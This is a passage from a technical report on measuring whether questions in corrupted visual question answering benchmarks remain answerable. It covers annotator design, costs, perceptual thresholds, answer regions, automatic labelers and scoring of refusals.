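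Only 35.7% of the answerable questions kept their original answer, while 43.6% changed to BLIP's answer. The original answer was wrong for nearly two thirds of the questions that people could still answer. Blur should make original answers wrong much less often, because it changes neither the question nor the scene. Still, a yes-or-no answerability label would have hidden these errors, which is a good reason to have annotators give the answer.

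It is also better to let annotators type the answer. The two percentages leave about 21% of the answerable questions unaccounted for, presumably those for which workers chose the random answer. Some workers may have picked it because none of the three options fitted, and others may have clicked carelessly. Typed answers would distinguish these two cases.

The reasons that Guo and colleagues offered workers fit corrupted images poorly. Workers most often chose "being unclear to comprehend", which could describe a muddled question or an unreadable picture, and the list had no entry for image quality. The two VizWiz refusals divide the cases more usefully. Guo and colleagues also found signs that workers were less confident when they called a question unanswerable, so three votes may be too few for borderline images.

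### What the clean copy adds

VizWiz alone can't show whether blur hid the date on a milk carton or the date was never in the picture. Someone building a corrupted benchmark from clean pictures knows the date is there, because annotators have already read it in the clean copy. If new annotators can't read it in the blurred copy, the blur hid it.

The new group is a complication, however. Some people will fail on a perfectly good picture, or will word the answer oddly. Kang and colleagues' annotators missed 3.3% of clean items even though those items had passed a strict screening. The builder should therefore put the clean images through the second round too, as level 0, with people who have not seen them. The loss that the corruption caused is then

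$$L_{A,s,t} = S_{0,t} - S_{A,s,t},$$

where $S_{0,t}$ is the share of answers that survive with no corruption at all. If 96% survive at level 0 and 80% at level 3, the corruption accounts for 16 points, not 20.

The clean copy also lets us check the refusals. An annotator who says that the answer is not in the picture when shown a blurred copy has given the wrong reason. This mistake cannot be detected in VizWiz. If annotators made it in, say, a fifth of their refusals on blurred copies, it would probably be common in VizWiz too, where 20% of questions were unanswerable although the image was recognizable. With cropped copies, "not in the picture" may be right.

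### Cost and sample size

Suppose a builder has 200 pairs and applies four corruptions at five levels. That makes 4,000 corrupted copies, and five annotators per copy make 20,000 judgments.

Chiu and colleagues paid workers $0.132 per image, and the workers took 47 seconds on average. The price is per worker rather than per group of five, since otherwise the reported $3,829 spent on unrecognizable images would be about five times too high. At these rates, the 20,000 judgments cost $2,640 and take 261 hours, which is about $10 an hour. Those workers wrote a full sentence and marked flaws, so a brief answer might take less time, though reading a damaged label might take more.

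The checks raise the cost of relabeling. Kang and colleagues rejected 27 of their 300 candidate items, and at that rate the builder would have to screen 220 pairs to keep 200.

| Task | Judgments | Cost | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted copies | 20,000 | $2,640 | 261 |
| Screening 220 clean pairs | 1,100 | $145 | 14 |
| Level 0, with new annotators | 1,000 | $132 | 13 |
| Guesses from a blank image | 1,000 | $132 | 13 |
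| Flaw labels for 20 copies per corruption and level | 2,000 | $264 | 26 |
| Total | 25,100 | $3,313 | 328 |

No annotator may see two versions of an image, so each can judge at most 200 corrupted copies, and the builder needs at least 100 annotators. The builder divides the pairs into 20 groups of ten and gives the first annotator group 1 with mild blur, group 2 with stronger blur, and so on through all 20 combinations of corruption and level. The next annotator gets the same groups with the combinations shifted by one. Every annotator then sees ten pairs in each combination, so a person who refuses too readily lowers all the survival rates by a similar amount.

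If 80% of answers survive at one level of one corruption, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{200}} \approx 0.055,$$

or about 5.5 percentage points either way. The 200 in the formula is the number of pairs. Five votes on the milk carton help to settle whether the date is legible on that carton, but they are no evidence about other pictures. With the same budget and three annotators per copy, the builder could cover 333 pairs and get the margin down to 4.3 points, at the price of more mistakes about individual copies.

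Measuring each question type separately requires more pairs. If the 200 pairs include 50 each of four types, the margin for a single type is about 11 points. That is enough to show that heavy blur makes text questions unanswerable but not color questions, but too wide to compare neighboring severity levels very confidently. A margin of 5.5 points for every type requires 800 pairs, which cost $10,560 for the corrupted copies alone. Comparisons between levels are somewhat more precise than these margins suggest, because the same pairs appear at every level.

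If a question that becomes unanswerable at one severity level stays unanswerable at higher levels, the builder can save money by testing level 3 first. If the question is still answerable there, annotators test level 4 and, if it is answerable again, level 5. Otherwise they test level 2 and, if it is still unanswerable, level 1. No pair then needs more than three of the five levels, which caps the cost at $1,584. The rejection rates in SCEval never fell as severity rose, so the assumption is reasonable for most corruptions. The builder should still test all five levels on a few dozen pairs, since brightening a dark picture can make it easier to read.

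A sample of this kind shows how many answers survive in each cell, but not which ones survive in the unlabeled copies. Labeling all 1.12 million image-question pairs of the Visual Robustness Benchmark with five annotators each would cost about $739,000. A builder who needs a label for every copy would have to use model-generated labels, after checking them against the human sample.

### How the labels can go wrong

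Annotators may answer from the question alone. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "yellow" when asked the color of a green banana, because bananas in its training data are usually yellow. People who see only a dark smear could easily do the same, and if the benchmark's recorded answer is "yellow", their guess will count as a surviving answer.

To test whether people can guess answers from the question alone, the builder can show a separate group each question above a gray rectangle and ask for a best guess. Under the ordinary instructions, people would refuse to answer because they know the rectangle contains nothing, whereas they might try to answer from a blurred picture. If two of five people guess an answer correctly from the rectangle, a correct answer from a corrupted copy is weak evidence that anything was visible. The builder should report survival rates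 with and without such questions.

Kang and colleagues ran tests of this kind on models but not on people. Models that saw only the four answer options chose correctly 29.96% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Answer options are also a problem with human annotators, because if five people guess at random among four options, at least three will be right about 10% of the time. Typed answers mostly avoid this. In either format, a survival rate that levels off at high severity, with many wrong answers and few refusals, suggests guessing.

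Lucky guesses are most likely on yes/no questions, which make up about 40% of the original VQA dataset, according to *Survey of Visual Question Answering*. If five annotators guess at random between yes and no, the majority is right half the time. If they guessed this way on every yes/no question, about 20% of the dataset would seem answerable even with completely black images. Requiring all five to be right would lower the error rate on yes/no questions from 50% to 3%, but one careless annotator could then make an answerable question seem unanswerable.

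Even without guessing, an annotator can give the correct answer when the image is too corrupted to support it. Asked whether there is a dog in a very dark picture, a careful person may see no dog and answer "no" in good faith. If the clean picture has no dog either, the answer counts as surviving, although the annotator could not have seen a dog even if there had been one. If answers survive much more often at high severity when the correct answer is "no" than when it is "yes", annotators are treating what they can't see as absent.

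Guo and colleagues removed yes/no questions from their dataset for a different reason, which is that negating such a question usually just flips the answer. Removing them would work here too, but it would leave 40% of a typical benchmark untested. It seems better to give them their own cells, a stricter threshold, and equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

Memory of the clean version is easier to prevent, provided the software tracks who has seen which image. Tracking may miss people who have two accounts or who remember a popular picture from an earlier job. If a few annotators keep reading details at level 5 that nobody else can read, they may have seen the clean version.

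Screens and zoom are harder to control. Chiu and colleagues let workers zoom in, pan and rotate, and a benchmark builder should do the same, because a person who needed the answer would use these controls. But if only some annotators zoom, some will answer from a corrupted image that others refuse. The task can open every image at the same size, remind annotators of the zoom button before they refuse, and record whether they used it. The screen matters most for darkened images, since an image that looks black on a dim phone may be legible on a bright monitor. A short test at the start, with dark gray shapes on black and a line of small print, would identify unsuitable screens. If refusals still vary with the type of device, part of the measured loss comes from the screens.

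### A single limit for each corruption

A benchmark builder might find the level at which a corruption starts to make images difficult for people and test models only below that level, instead of asking annotators about every corrupted copy. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) develops this approach for image classifiers in safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars.

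They first needed a measure of damage that does not depend on a program's settings. A given increase in brightness washes out a bright picture but may improve a dark one. For a clean image $x$ and a changed image $x'$, they define the visual change as

$$\Delta_v(x,x') = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \mathrm{VSNR}(x,x')=\infty \text{ or } \mathrm{VIF}(x,x')>1, \\ 1-\mathrm{VIF}(x,x') & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

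VIF, or visual information fidelity, estimates how much of the clean image's visual information remains. It is 1 for an image as good as the original, close to 0 when almost nothing is left, and above 1 when the change improves the image. VSNR, the visual signal-to-noise ratio, is infinite when people can't see the change. So $\Delta_v$ runs from 0, when there is no visible harm, to 1, when the image is completely destroyed.

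Hu and colleagues then require a model to preserve correctness, but only within the range of change that people tolerate:

$$m(f, f^*, P_{T,t_c}) \ge m(f, f^*, P_X).$$

Here $m$ is the accuracy of model $f$ against the true labels $f^*$. $P_X$ stands for the original images, and $P_{T,t_c}$ for images changed by transformation $T$ with $\Delta_v \le t_c$. The limit $t_c$ is the amount of change at which human accuracy begins to fall significantly. A model that fails on an image beyond this limit does not violate the requirement.

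To find the limits, Hu and colleagues showed about 2,000 people pictures for 200 milliseconds each and asked whether each picture contained a car. They used 1,000 pairs of original and changed images for each of eight transformations. Five people judged each image, and no one saw two versions of the same picture. Hu and colleagues then sorted the results by $\Delta_v$, smoothed them, and tested where accuracy dropped below its level on the originals.

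People tolerated defocus blur up to 0.98, JPEG compression up to 0.94 and Gaussian noise up to 0.91, but color jitter only up to 0.48. They could still tell whether a picture contained a car when blur had, by this measure, destroyed almost all of its visual information. The brightness limit is 0.87 in the results table but 0.8 in a worked example in the text.

Nobody could read an expiration date at that level of blur. The limit of 0.98 applies to a single easy question. Hu and colleagues say their data are specific to the task, the kind of image and the transformation, and in visual question answering every question is in effect a new task. Even for cars, their limit for JPEG compression fell from 0.94 to 0.60 when they switched to CIFAR-10, whose images are very small.

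Setting one limit per corruption can keep questions that nobody can answer or discard questions that people still can. Suppose that a blur with $\Delta_v = 0.5$ makes every answer in small print unreadable and affects no other questions. If small print accounts for 10 of 200 questions, human accuracy drops by 5 points, which a significance test could easily miss. If it does, the limit stays above 0.5 and the benchmark keeps the 10 unanswerable questions. If small print accounts for 100 of the questions, the drop is obvious, the limit falls below 0.5, and the benchmark loses the 100 other questions that people can still answer.

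A separate limit for each question type would help a good deal, though dates are also printed in different sizes. The method also doesn't cover cropping, the nearest artificial equivalent of bad framing. Shen, Hu and colleagues (2024) note in *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* that a measure based on VIF works only for changes to pixel values, not for geometric ones.

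The brief display is another obstacle. Hu and colleagues showed each image for 200 milliseconds to make the comparison between people and machines fair, but that is too short to find a date on a carton, let alone zoom in on it. Measuring limits this way would mean treating many answers as lost when people could read them in a few seconds.

Even so, the visual-change measure can help a builder plan the sample. Recording $\Delta_v$ for every corrupted copy would show whether level 3 damages some pictures far more than others. The builder could also use the findings of Shen and colleagues to choose the four corruptions. They asked 7,718 people to sort pictures into 16 categories under 14 corruptions and found that some corruptions, such as the different types of noise, affected people similarly. A builder could therefore have people judge one type of noise and apply the result to the others.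 This is safest for questions about objects, since some types of noise may damage thin printed strokes more than others do.

Hu and colleagues tried to find out whether results from a sample hold for the rest of a dataset. They drew two random subsets, each with 60% of their images, and got accuracy curves that matched the curve for the full set. The test is weak because each subset makes up most of the full set. Comparing two halves with no images in common would have been more convincing, and a builder with 200 pairs can easily do this.

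### Where the answer is in the picture

A measure of change over the whole image can't show whether the damage reached the part needed to answer the question. For example, blacking out the date on a milk carton barely changes the photograph as a whole. Guo and colleagues found that blacking out the relevant object made questions unanswerable more often than any of the other four changes they tested.

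Chen and colleagues had workers outline the image region that shows the answer, a task known as answer grounding, for 9,998 VizWiz questions. They left out unanswerable questions, questions with several parts, and those without a majority answer or a single clear region. Two workers outlined each answer, and the researchers kept the larger outline because the smaller one was usually part of it.

Text answers usually occupied small regions, while colors occupied larger ones. In the test set, 1,456 of 2,373 regions (61%) covered no more than a third of the picture. Most regions were near the middle, so a corruption that damages only the edges will miss many answers. However, Chen and colleagues' selection excludes every photograph in which the answer was outside the frame.

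With such an outline on the clean image, a builder can calculate how much of the answer a corruption covers. Let $R$ be the pixels inside the outline and $M$ the pixels that the corruption hides or cuts away. The share of the answer region that it hits is

$$h = \frac{|R \cap M|}{|R|}.$$

A black patch over 10% of the carton photograph may cover the whole date ($h = 1$) or none of it ($h = 0$). The severity level is the same in both cases, but only the first patch removes the answer. If annotators' votes follow $h$ closely, the builder can ask them to label only the copies in which the patch covers part of the date.

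Blur and noise affect every pixel, so $h$ is always 1 and is useless. For these corruptions, the builder can instead calculate $\Delta_v$ inside the outline or compare the width of the blur with the size of the detail. A blur several pixels wide hardly changes the color of a shirt that fills the frame, but it merges letters that are eight pixels tall.

The VizWiz outlines suggest that the size of the region matters for real flaws as well. Among answerable test questions, the region covered an average of 28% of the picture when the image had no quality issues, 47% when it had some, and 83% when they were severe. Questions about color accompanied 82% of the severe images. Severe flaws had probably made small details unreadable, so the questions that could still be answered were mostly about large patches of color. But there are only 92 severe images, and people who ask about the color of a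 shirt may also hold the phone so close that the picture blurs.

The benchmark's builder needs outlines of the answers in the clean images, but may be able to reuse some that already exist. Chen and colleagues compare their dataset with VQS and VQA-X, in which people outlined answers in images from COCO. VQAv2's images also come from COCO. Where no outlines exist, 200 pairs are few enough to outline by hand.

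The outlines can't replace the annotators' answers. Chen and colleagues told workers to include everything that would lead to the answer, so the outline for a question about a shirt's color includes the whole shirt. When a patch covers half the outline ($h = 0.5$), the shirt's color is still obvious, but a date usually can't be recovered.

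## Labeling answerability automatically

Paying people to label every copy in a benchmark as large as the Visual Robustness Benchmark would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, so its builder would want software to produce most of the labels. Candidates include programs that rate image quality, classifiers trained on the VizWiz labels, and vision-language models. None of these is accurate enough to use without human checks, and some of their mistakes would hide the failures that a robustness benchmark is meant to find.

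### Image-quality scores

The option that takes the fewest resources is a no-reference quality predictor, a program that rates an image without seeing a clean original. Chiu and colleagues tried five of these programs, and all five failed to separate recognizable VizWiz images from unrecognizable ones. BRISQUE and NIQE use hand-designed image statistics, while CNN-NRIQA, DNN-NRIQA and NIMA are neural networks trained on collections of rated images.

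One of Chiu and colleagues' two explanations, the difference between artificial and real flaws, should matter less for a corrupted benchmark, because its images also have artificial flaws. But a builder who has the clean images hardly needs a no-reference predictor, since a measure such as visual information fidelity can compare each corrupted copy with its original.

Their other explanation, that an ugly image can still be recognizable, also applies to corrupted images, and the problem is worse when there is a question to answer. A blurred picture of a milk carton gets the same quality score whether the question is about the carton's color or its date.

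Training on more realistic pictures does not solve this problem. *Helping Visually Impaired People Take Better Quality Pictures* (Mandal, Ghadiyaram and colleagues, 2023) introduced the LIVE-Meta database, which has 39,660 VizWiz images and a patch cropped from each. Almost 4,000 people rated quality from 0 to 100 and marked whether the picture was blurry, shaky, too bright, too dark or grainy. Each image received about 34 ratings. The predictor trained on these ratings, P2P++, gives a quality score and a score for each distortion.

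P2P++ therefore measures how good a picture looks. Mandal and colleagues deliberately left out framing, and their raters saw no questions, so a sharp photograph of the wrong side of a carton should score well. P2P++ can also rate parts of a picture, which is more promising. A builder who has outlined the date on the clean carton could get a score for that area alone, though nobody seems to have tested whether these scores predict legibility.

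When Mandal and colleagues turned the share of raters who marked a distortion into a yes-or-no label, the agreement between two random halves of the raters fell by 17% to 34%. They trained on the shares instead. An answerability predictor would probably also do better if trained on the share of annotators who got the answer than on a label that changes at three votes out of five.

### Classifiers trained on the VizWiz labels

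A classifier can learn from the human labels directly. Researchers usually score these classifiers by average precision. Precision is the share of flagged questions that really are unanswerable, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions that the classifier flags. To compute average precision, they rank all questions from most to least likely to be unanswerable and move the cutoff down the list:

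$$\mathrm{AP} = \sum_n (R_n - R_{n-1})\,P_n,$$

where $P_n$ and $R_n$ are the precision and recall at the $n$-th cutoff. Suppose that three of ten questions are unanswerable and the classifier ranks them first, second and fifth. Precision is 1, 1 and 3/5 at the points where it finds them, so the average precision is 0.87, or 87 on the percentage scale used below. A random ranking scores roughly the share of questions that are unanswerable.

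Chiu and colleagues first trained a classifier to predict recognizability from the image alone. They trained two new layers on top of ResNet-152, a network already trained to name objects. The classifier reached an average precision of 80.0 and found 75.1% of the unrecognizable images. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 71.2. This implies a precision of about 68%, so nearly a third of the images it flagged as unrecognizable were recognizable according to the annotators.

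Such errors did little harm in the use Chiu and colleagues intended, which was to discard bad pictures before paying people to caption them. One captioning program scored 42.9 on a standard measure when trained on pictures the classifier had chosen, compared with 43.6 for pictures people had chosen and 41.9 for a random selection of the same size. The errors matter more for a benchmark, which loses some of its most informative cases if the classifier discards difficult pictures that people can still read.

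To predict answerability, the classifier needs the question as well as the image. Deuser, Habel and colleagues (2022) achieved the highest score below in *Less Is More* by training only linear layers on CLIP's image and text features, leaving CLIP unchanged.

| Source | Year | Method | Average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurari and colleagues | 2018 | Existing detector of irrelevant questions | 30.6 |
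| Gurari and colleagues | 2018 | Image alone | 64 |
| Gurari and colleagues | 2018 | Image and question | 71.7 |
| Chiu and colleagues | 2020 | Image and question, with recognizability predicted too | 74.0 |
| Le and colleagues | 2021 | Transformer networks for image and question | 76.96 |
| Deuser and colleagues | 2022 | Linear layers on CLIP features, two models combined | 83.78 |

These results are historical and do not represent the current state of the art in AI. Le and colleagues published the transformer paper in 2021, although one copy is dated September 2026. The test sets differ, so gaps of two or three points mean little. Much of the progress seems to come from better pretrained networks. Without pretraining, Le and colleagues' model scored only 58.95.

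Their comparison also shows the chance level on the official test set, whose labels are secret. They describe a program called VWTest as the best entry in the 2020 contest, with an average precision of 26.84 and an F1 score of 42.32. A program that called every question unanswerable would get exactly this F1 score if 26.84% of the questions were unanswerable. VWTest was therefore almost certainly giving every question the same score, which puts chance at an average precision of about 27, only slightly below the irrelevance detector's 30.6.

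That detector was trained on good photographs paired with unrelated questions, which prepared it poorly for blur or a finger over the lens. More recent detectors can have the same limitation. *CLIP-UP* (2025) deals with multiple-choice problems in which no option is correct, the options don't fit the question, or the question doesn't fit the picture. These categories don't include questions that can't be answered because the picture is blurred.

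Adding the question raised the score of Gurari and colleagues' classifier from 64 to 71.7, which confirms that answerability depends on more than the image. But the classifier may have learned from the question's wording alone, without checking whether the image showed what was asked about. Bhattacharya and colleagues trained models to predict why answers to a question would differ. A model that saw only the question predicted when the reason would be that the image lacked the answer with an average precision of 54.43, slightly better than the 50.38 of a model that saw only the image. Even when the reason was low image quality, the question alone scored 35.38, compared with 23.59 for chance.

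The question's wording is much less useful for predicting answerability in a corrupted benchmark, where the question stays the same at every severity level. A classifier may have learned that questions about dates are often unanswerable, but it can't use that pattern to determine whether the date became unreadable at level 2 or level 4.

Classification errors also matter more when a corruption removes few answers. Chiu and colleagues' best answerability model found 82.3% of the unanswerable questions, and its F1 score of 67.9 implies that it also flagged about 24% of the answerable ones. If these rates held for a mild corruption that removes 5% of the answers, the model would flag 27% of the corrupted copies, but people could still answer about 85% of those. A benchmark builder who relied on these flags would greatly overestimate how many answers the corruption had removed.

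### Asking a general model

Someone labeling answerability today would probably ask a vision-language model whether each question can be answered, rather than use a specialized classifier. *From Knowing to Abstaining* (He and Chen, 2026) tested this approach on 300 questions about ordinary photographs, half of them unanswerable. Three models without public weights correctly identified an average of 94.9% of the unanswerable questions but only 68.4% of the answerable ones. Eight models with public weights averaged 78.0% and 77.2%, respectively.

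The closed models therefore rejected nearly a third of the questions that the photographs could answer. On a corrupted benchmark, such models would label many questions unanswerable even though the corrupted images could still answer them. The rates may be quite different there, since He and Chen's photographs were not deliberately corrupted. Their labels also contain errors: AI models wrote and screened the questions, and a manual check of 100 test examples found that 93% of the annotations were accurate.

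A model trained on the builder's own corrupted images could gain accuracy by recognizing the corruption instead of judging whether the question can be answered. He and Chen examined TUBench, a benchmark in which some unanswerable questions are about tables with blanked-out cells. A small classifier that never saw the questions identified these cases from the images with more than 99% accuracy, presumably because it had learned to spot the blanks. Similarly, a classifier trained on blurred copies could learn that heavy blur usually makes questions unanswerable, and reject the question about the carton's color along with the one about its date. To detect this, the builder should measure accuracy within a single corruption and severity level, where the amount of blur is little help in predicting answerability.

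### The model's own answers as the test

A builder can also skip the question of answerability and see whether a model still answers correctly. Liu, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Right this way*, used this idea to produce training data for models that tell blind users which way to move the camera. They needed many photographs with part of the answer cut off, and made them from VizWiz pictures in which workers had outlined the answer:

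1. Ask a model the question about the original picture, and continue only if it answers correctly.
2. Crop the picture from the left, right, top or bottom so that part of the answer region is missing. The share removed ranges from 10% to 90%.
3. Ask the same question about the cropped picture.
4. If the answer is still correct, label the crop "leave it unchanged". If it is wrong, label it with the direction of the missing part, such as "left" when the crop removed the left side.

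An answer counts as correct if enough of its words, ignoring common ones such as "the", also occur in the recorded answer. This rule accepts vague answers too easily and penalizes wordy ones. If the recorded answer is "14 March", the reply "March" scores 100%, while "expiration date printed: 14 March" scores only 40%. A crop could therefore get the wrong label just because the model phrased its answer differently.

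To test the trained models, Liu and colleagues collected human labels for about 1,400 unanswerable questions from the VizWiz validation set. Twenty-six annotators split the questions and judged whether moving the camera could help, another action such as zooming or changing the exposure could help, or nothing would. Four other people reviewed the labels. The final set has 291 questions that moving the camera might make answerable and 230 that probably nothing would.

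The remaining 860 or so are harder to interpret. Liu and colleagues attribute them to disagreement between annotators in the main text, but their appendix shows that they also left out questions for which people chose another action. They do not report how many of these there were. That number would be particularly useful to someone studying blur or darkness, because it would include photographs that showed the right thing badly. The 291 are about 21% of the unanswerable questions, which is a rough minimum for how often better aim might have helped, though nobody retook the photographs to check.

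The automatic labels were good enough for training. After training on them, the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 chose the right advice for 63% of the test questions, up from 53% and slightly above GPT-4o's 60%. On questions where the camera had to move, its accuracy rose from 1% to 43%. The test also included 300 answerable questions, for which the right advice was to leave the picture unchanged.

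These labels would be much less suitable for a robustness benchmark, because they depend on the model that produced them. Nobody checked whether the cropped pictures still showed the answer. If a crop removes a harmless strip of the carton and the model then misreads the date, the procedure records the answer as lost, even though anyone could still read it. Liu and colleagues can tolerate this error, since a model that can't read a picture may reasonably ask for a better one. In a benchmark, the same error would keep the misreading from being counted as a failure of the model.

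Suppose people can answer 160 of 200 questions after a corruption. A fragile model answers 110 of those 160 correctly and guesses 10 of the other 40 correctly. If the builder labels answers as surviving only when the model gets them right, the measured survival rate is 60% instead of 80%. People can still see 50 of the 80 answers marked as lost. If the builder then tests the same model on the 120 answers marked as surviving, it scores 100% because its own correct answers determined which ones were included.

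Using a different model as the labeler avoids the perfect score but may not remove the bias, because models can share weaknesses. LLaVA-1.5 and the answerability classifiers by Deuser and colleagues both use image encoders from CLIP. Massiceti and colleagues estimated that, on pictures taken by blind people, blur lowered the accuracy of ten versions of CLIP by 2.5 to 14.2 percentage points and rotation by 5.2 to 16 points. A labeler built on CLIP might mark a blurred answer as lost for the same reason that LLaVA gets it wrong, which would make LLaVA look more robust than it is.

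Models also make the opposite mistake. Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, blurred the images of twelve benchmarks in seven steps, until the outlines of objects were indistinguishable. On RePOPE, a set of yes-or-no questions about whether an object is present, about half the models' answers stayed the same at every step, and more than 90% of those were correct. A labeler that behaved this way would mark questions as still answerable when the pictures show almost nothing.

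Zhou and colleagues require an answer to stay the same at every step, which makes random agreement unlikely. A model guessing at random on a yes-or-no question would match its original answer at all seven steps less than 1% of the time. The rule does not help when the model relies on a fixed expectation, such as that a kitchen contains a sink, because blur does not change that expectation. A builder should therefore also ask the labeling model each question without the picture, and distrust any answer it can get right that way.

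A correct answer that is hard to guess is still good evidence that the image contains the answer. If a model reads a nine-digit serial number from a blurred copy, the number must be recoverable from the image, although a person might not be able to read it. A wrong answer is weak evidence that the number is gone, because the model may be bad at reading. Software is therefore more reliable for confirming that a question is answerable than for ruling it unanswerable.

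### Combining human and automatic labels

A defensible procedure uses people to measure how wrong the software is:

1. Have people label a random sample of copies for every corruption, severity level and question type.
2. Choose a labeling model that is not among the models to be tested and, if possible, does not share an image encoder with them.
3. Divide the sample into two halves with no images in common. Adjust the labeling model's scores on one half and measure its errors on the other, then swap the halves.
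4. Run the adjusted model on the unlabeled copies, and send those with middling scores to people.
5. Report the errors separately for each corruption and question type.

The adjustment in the third step is called calibration. If the model gives a group of copies a 70% chance of keeping their answers, people should be able to answer about 70% of them. Whether a question counts as answerable depends on the vote threshold. *Selectively Answering Visual Questions* (2024) counts a VizWiz validation question as answerable if at least one worker thought it was, which makes 75% of the questions answerable, compared with 68% in the labels Le and colleagues used. A model calibrated to one rule will be off by several percentage points under the other.

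The hand-labeled sample can also correct the overall share of lost answers. Let $p_i$ be 1 if the model marks copy $i$ as lost and 0 otherwise, and let $h_i$ be the same for the human label. With $N$ copies in total and $n$ in the random sample, the corrected share is

$$\hat{\lambda} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} (h_i - p_i).$$

If the model marks 30% of all copies as lost, and it marks 32% of the sample as lost while people mark 20%, the corrected share is 30% − (32% − 20%) = 18%.

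The correction helps only if the model agrees well with people. With 200 hand-labeled copies and 20% of answers lost, the human labels alone have a margin of error of about 5.5 percentage points. If the model disagrees with people on 10% of copies, erring equally often in each direction, the margin falls to about 4.4 points. With the error rates of He and Chen's closed models, it rises to about 6.3 points, so the builder would do better to report the human sample alone. A model that can't improve the estimate of the overall share is also a poor source of labels for individual copies.

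The software's two error rates should be reported separately because they bias the benchmark differently. Marking surviving answers as lost removes questions that models should have answered, while marking lost answers as surviving penalizes models for failing to read details that are no longer visible. A single accuracy figure can hide either problem. If the software is right about 95% of 900 copies with questions about objects and colors but only 60% of 100 copies with questions about small print, its overall accuracy is 91.5%, even though its labels for the small print are close to useless.

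A labeler's error rates on one corruption may not hold for another. Calibration on blur doesn't cover cases such as a date cut in half by a crop, so a builder who adds a new corruption should label a new sample by hand. The builder can estimate the risk beforehand by leaving one corruption out of the calibration and checking how much the errors on it increase.

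## Scoring models on answers that survive and answers that are lost

People, with or without help from software, label each corrupted copy of an image by whether the question about it can still be answered. Testers should score a model differently on the two groups, because the best reply is the recorded answer when the question can still be answered and a refusal when it can't.

Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly on clean images and 50% on corrupted copies, and the corruption has removed 30% of the answers. The usual robustness score is a drop of 30 points. Split by the labels, the same results might look like this:

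| | Share of questions | Clean accuracy | Corrupted accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surviving answers | 70% | 80% | 65% | 15 points |
| Lost answers | 30% | 80% | 15% | 65 points |
| All questions | 100% | 80% | 50% | 30 points |

The model's score fell 15 points on questions people could still answer, half the 30-point drop in the usual score. The questions whose answers were lost account for $0.3 \times 65 = 19.5$ of those 30 points.

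The example assumes that clean accuracy is the same in both groups, which is unlikely. Corruption tends to remove small print first, and small print may be harder for models to read on clean images too. If clean accuracy were 86% on the surviving answers and 66% on the lost ones, it would still be 80% overall, but the drop on surviving answers would be 21 points. The builder therefore has to calculate clean accuracy on exactly the questions whose answers survive.

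### How VQA accuracy treats a refusal

The standard score for VQAv2 and VizWiz is slightly more complicated than dividing the number of matches by three. It leaves out each of the ten annotators in turn and averages over the ten sets of nine:

$$\text{accuracy}(a) = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{j=1}^{10}\min\left(\frac{m_{-j}(a)}{3},\ 1\right),$$

where $m_{-j}(a)$ is the number of annotators other than $j$ who gave the answer $a$. If three people gave the model's answer, three of the ten sets contain only two matches and the other seven contain all three. The score is $(3 \times \tfrac{2}{3} + 7 \times 1)/10 = 0.9$. With four matches, every set contains at least three, and the score is 1.0. One match earns 0.3 and two earn 0.6.

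Four votes out of ten are therefore enough for full marks, so two contradictory replies can both earn them. If six workers read a date and four replied "unanswerable", the question counts as answerable under the half rule, but a model gets 1.0 for either reply. On the question about the tag number, "unanswerable" earns 1.0 for its five votes, "1545" earns 0.9 and the model number PP41L earns 0.6.

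Spelling differences can shift scores further toward "unanswerable". Six of ten workers read the expiration date on the bus pass, but they wrote it in four ways, so no spelling has more than three votes. Unless the scoring program merges the spellings, the date scores at most 0.9, and "unanswerable", with three votes, scores the same.

A model that replied "unanswerable" to every question in the 2018 release would score at least 28.6%, once the two special replies are merged. A VizWiz score therefore combines credit for reading the image with credit for declining to answer. In benchmarks made by corrupting VQAv2, by contrast, the ten answers to each question come from people who saw the clean image, so "unanswerable" will normally match none of them and score zero, however dark the corrupted copy is.

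The remedy is to score a model against the clean image's answers only when people could still get those answers from the corrupted copy, and to count a refusal as correct when they could not. Copies on which people disagreed belong to neither group.

### Product photographs that people could identify

The best evidence about answers that survive real flaws comes from Garg and colleagues, who used worker votes to keep only photographs that most workers could caption. Before building their test, they surveyed 86 blind and low-vision people who used AI tools to describe pictures. The most common complaint about product captions was that they were accurate but left out something essential, such as the flavor, so the researchers' labels include the brand and variety as well as the product.

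The final set has 1,859 photographs selected from 23,431 VizWiz training images. It excludes clothing, books, currency, screenshots and pictures with more than one product. A second researcher checked every label.

Four models captioned every photograph using the same prompt, producing 7,436 captions. Four researchers then marked the captions by hand, without knowing which model had written them or which flaws had been recorded. To count as correct, a caption had to name the product, brand and variety and contain no serious fabrication. "Soda" was acceptable for "soft drink", but "12-pack" was wrong for a single 12-ounce can. On 200 practice captions, the researchers' agreement scored 0.859 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

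| Flaws in the photograph | Photographs | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Llama 3.2 90B | Molmo 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 729 | 98.5% | 95.7% | 86.1% | 86.8% |
| Any | 1,130 | 74.9% | 71.7% | 44.1% | 36.1% |
| One flaw | 460 | 82.8% | 78.7% | 55.7% | 48.3% |
| Blur only | 143 | 78.3% | 79.0% | 49.7% | 51.7% |
| Framing only | 250 | 83.6% | 76.4% | 55.6% | 49.6% |
| Rotation only | 55 | 89.1% | 87.3% | 70.9% | 34.5% |
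| Several flaws | 670 | 69.4% | 66.9% | 36.1% | 27.8% |
| Blur and framing | 242 | 71.1% | 67.8% | 36.4% | 35.5% |
| Blur and rotation | 75 | 57.3% | 66.7% | 36.0% | 18.7% |
| Framing and rotation | 146 | 77.4% | 70.5% | 47.3% | 28.1% |
| Blur, framing and rotation | 132 | 63.6% | 65.2% | 27.3% | 15.9% |

Accuracy was about 24 points lower on flawed photographs than on unflawed ones for GPT-4.1 and Gemini, 42 points lower for Llama and 51 points lower for Molmo. The two sets show different products, so packaging could explain part of these gaps, but it seems to matter little, at least for GPT-4.1. If the flawed set had the same mix of rounded labels and large text panels as the unflawed set, GPT-4.1's accuracy on it would rise only from 74.9% to 75.4%.

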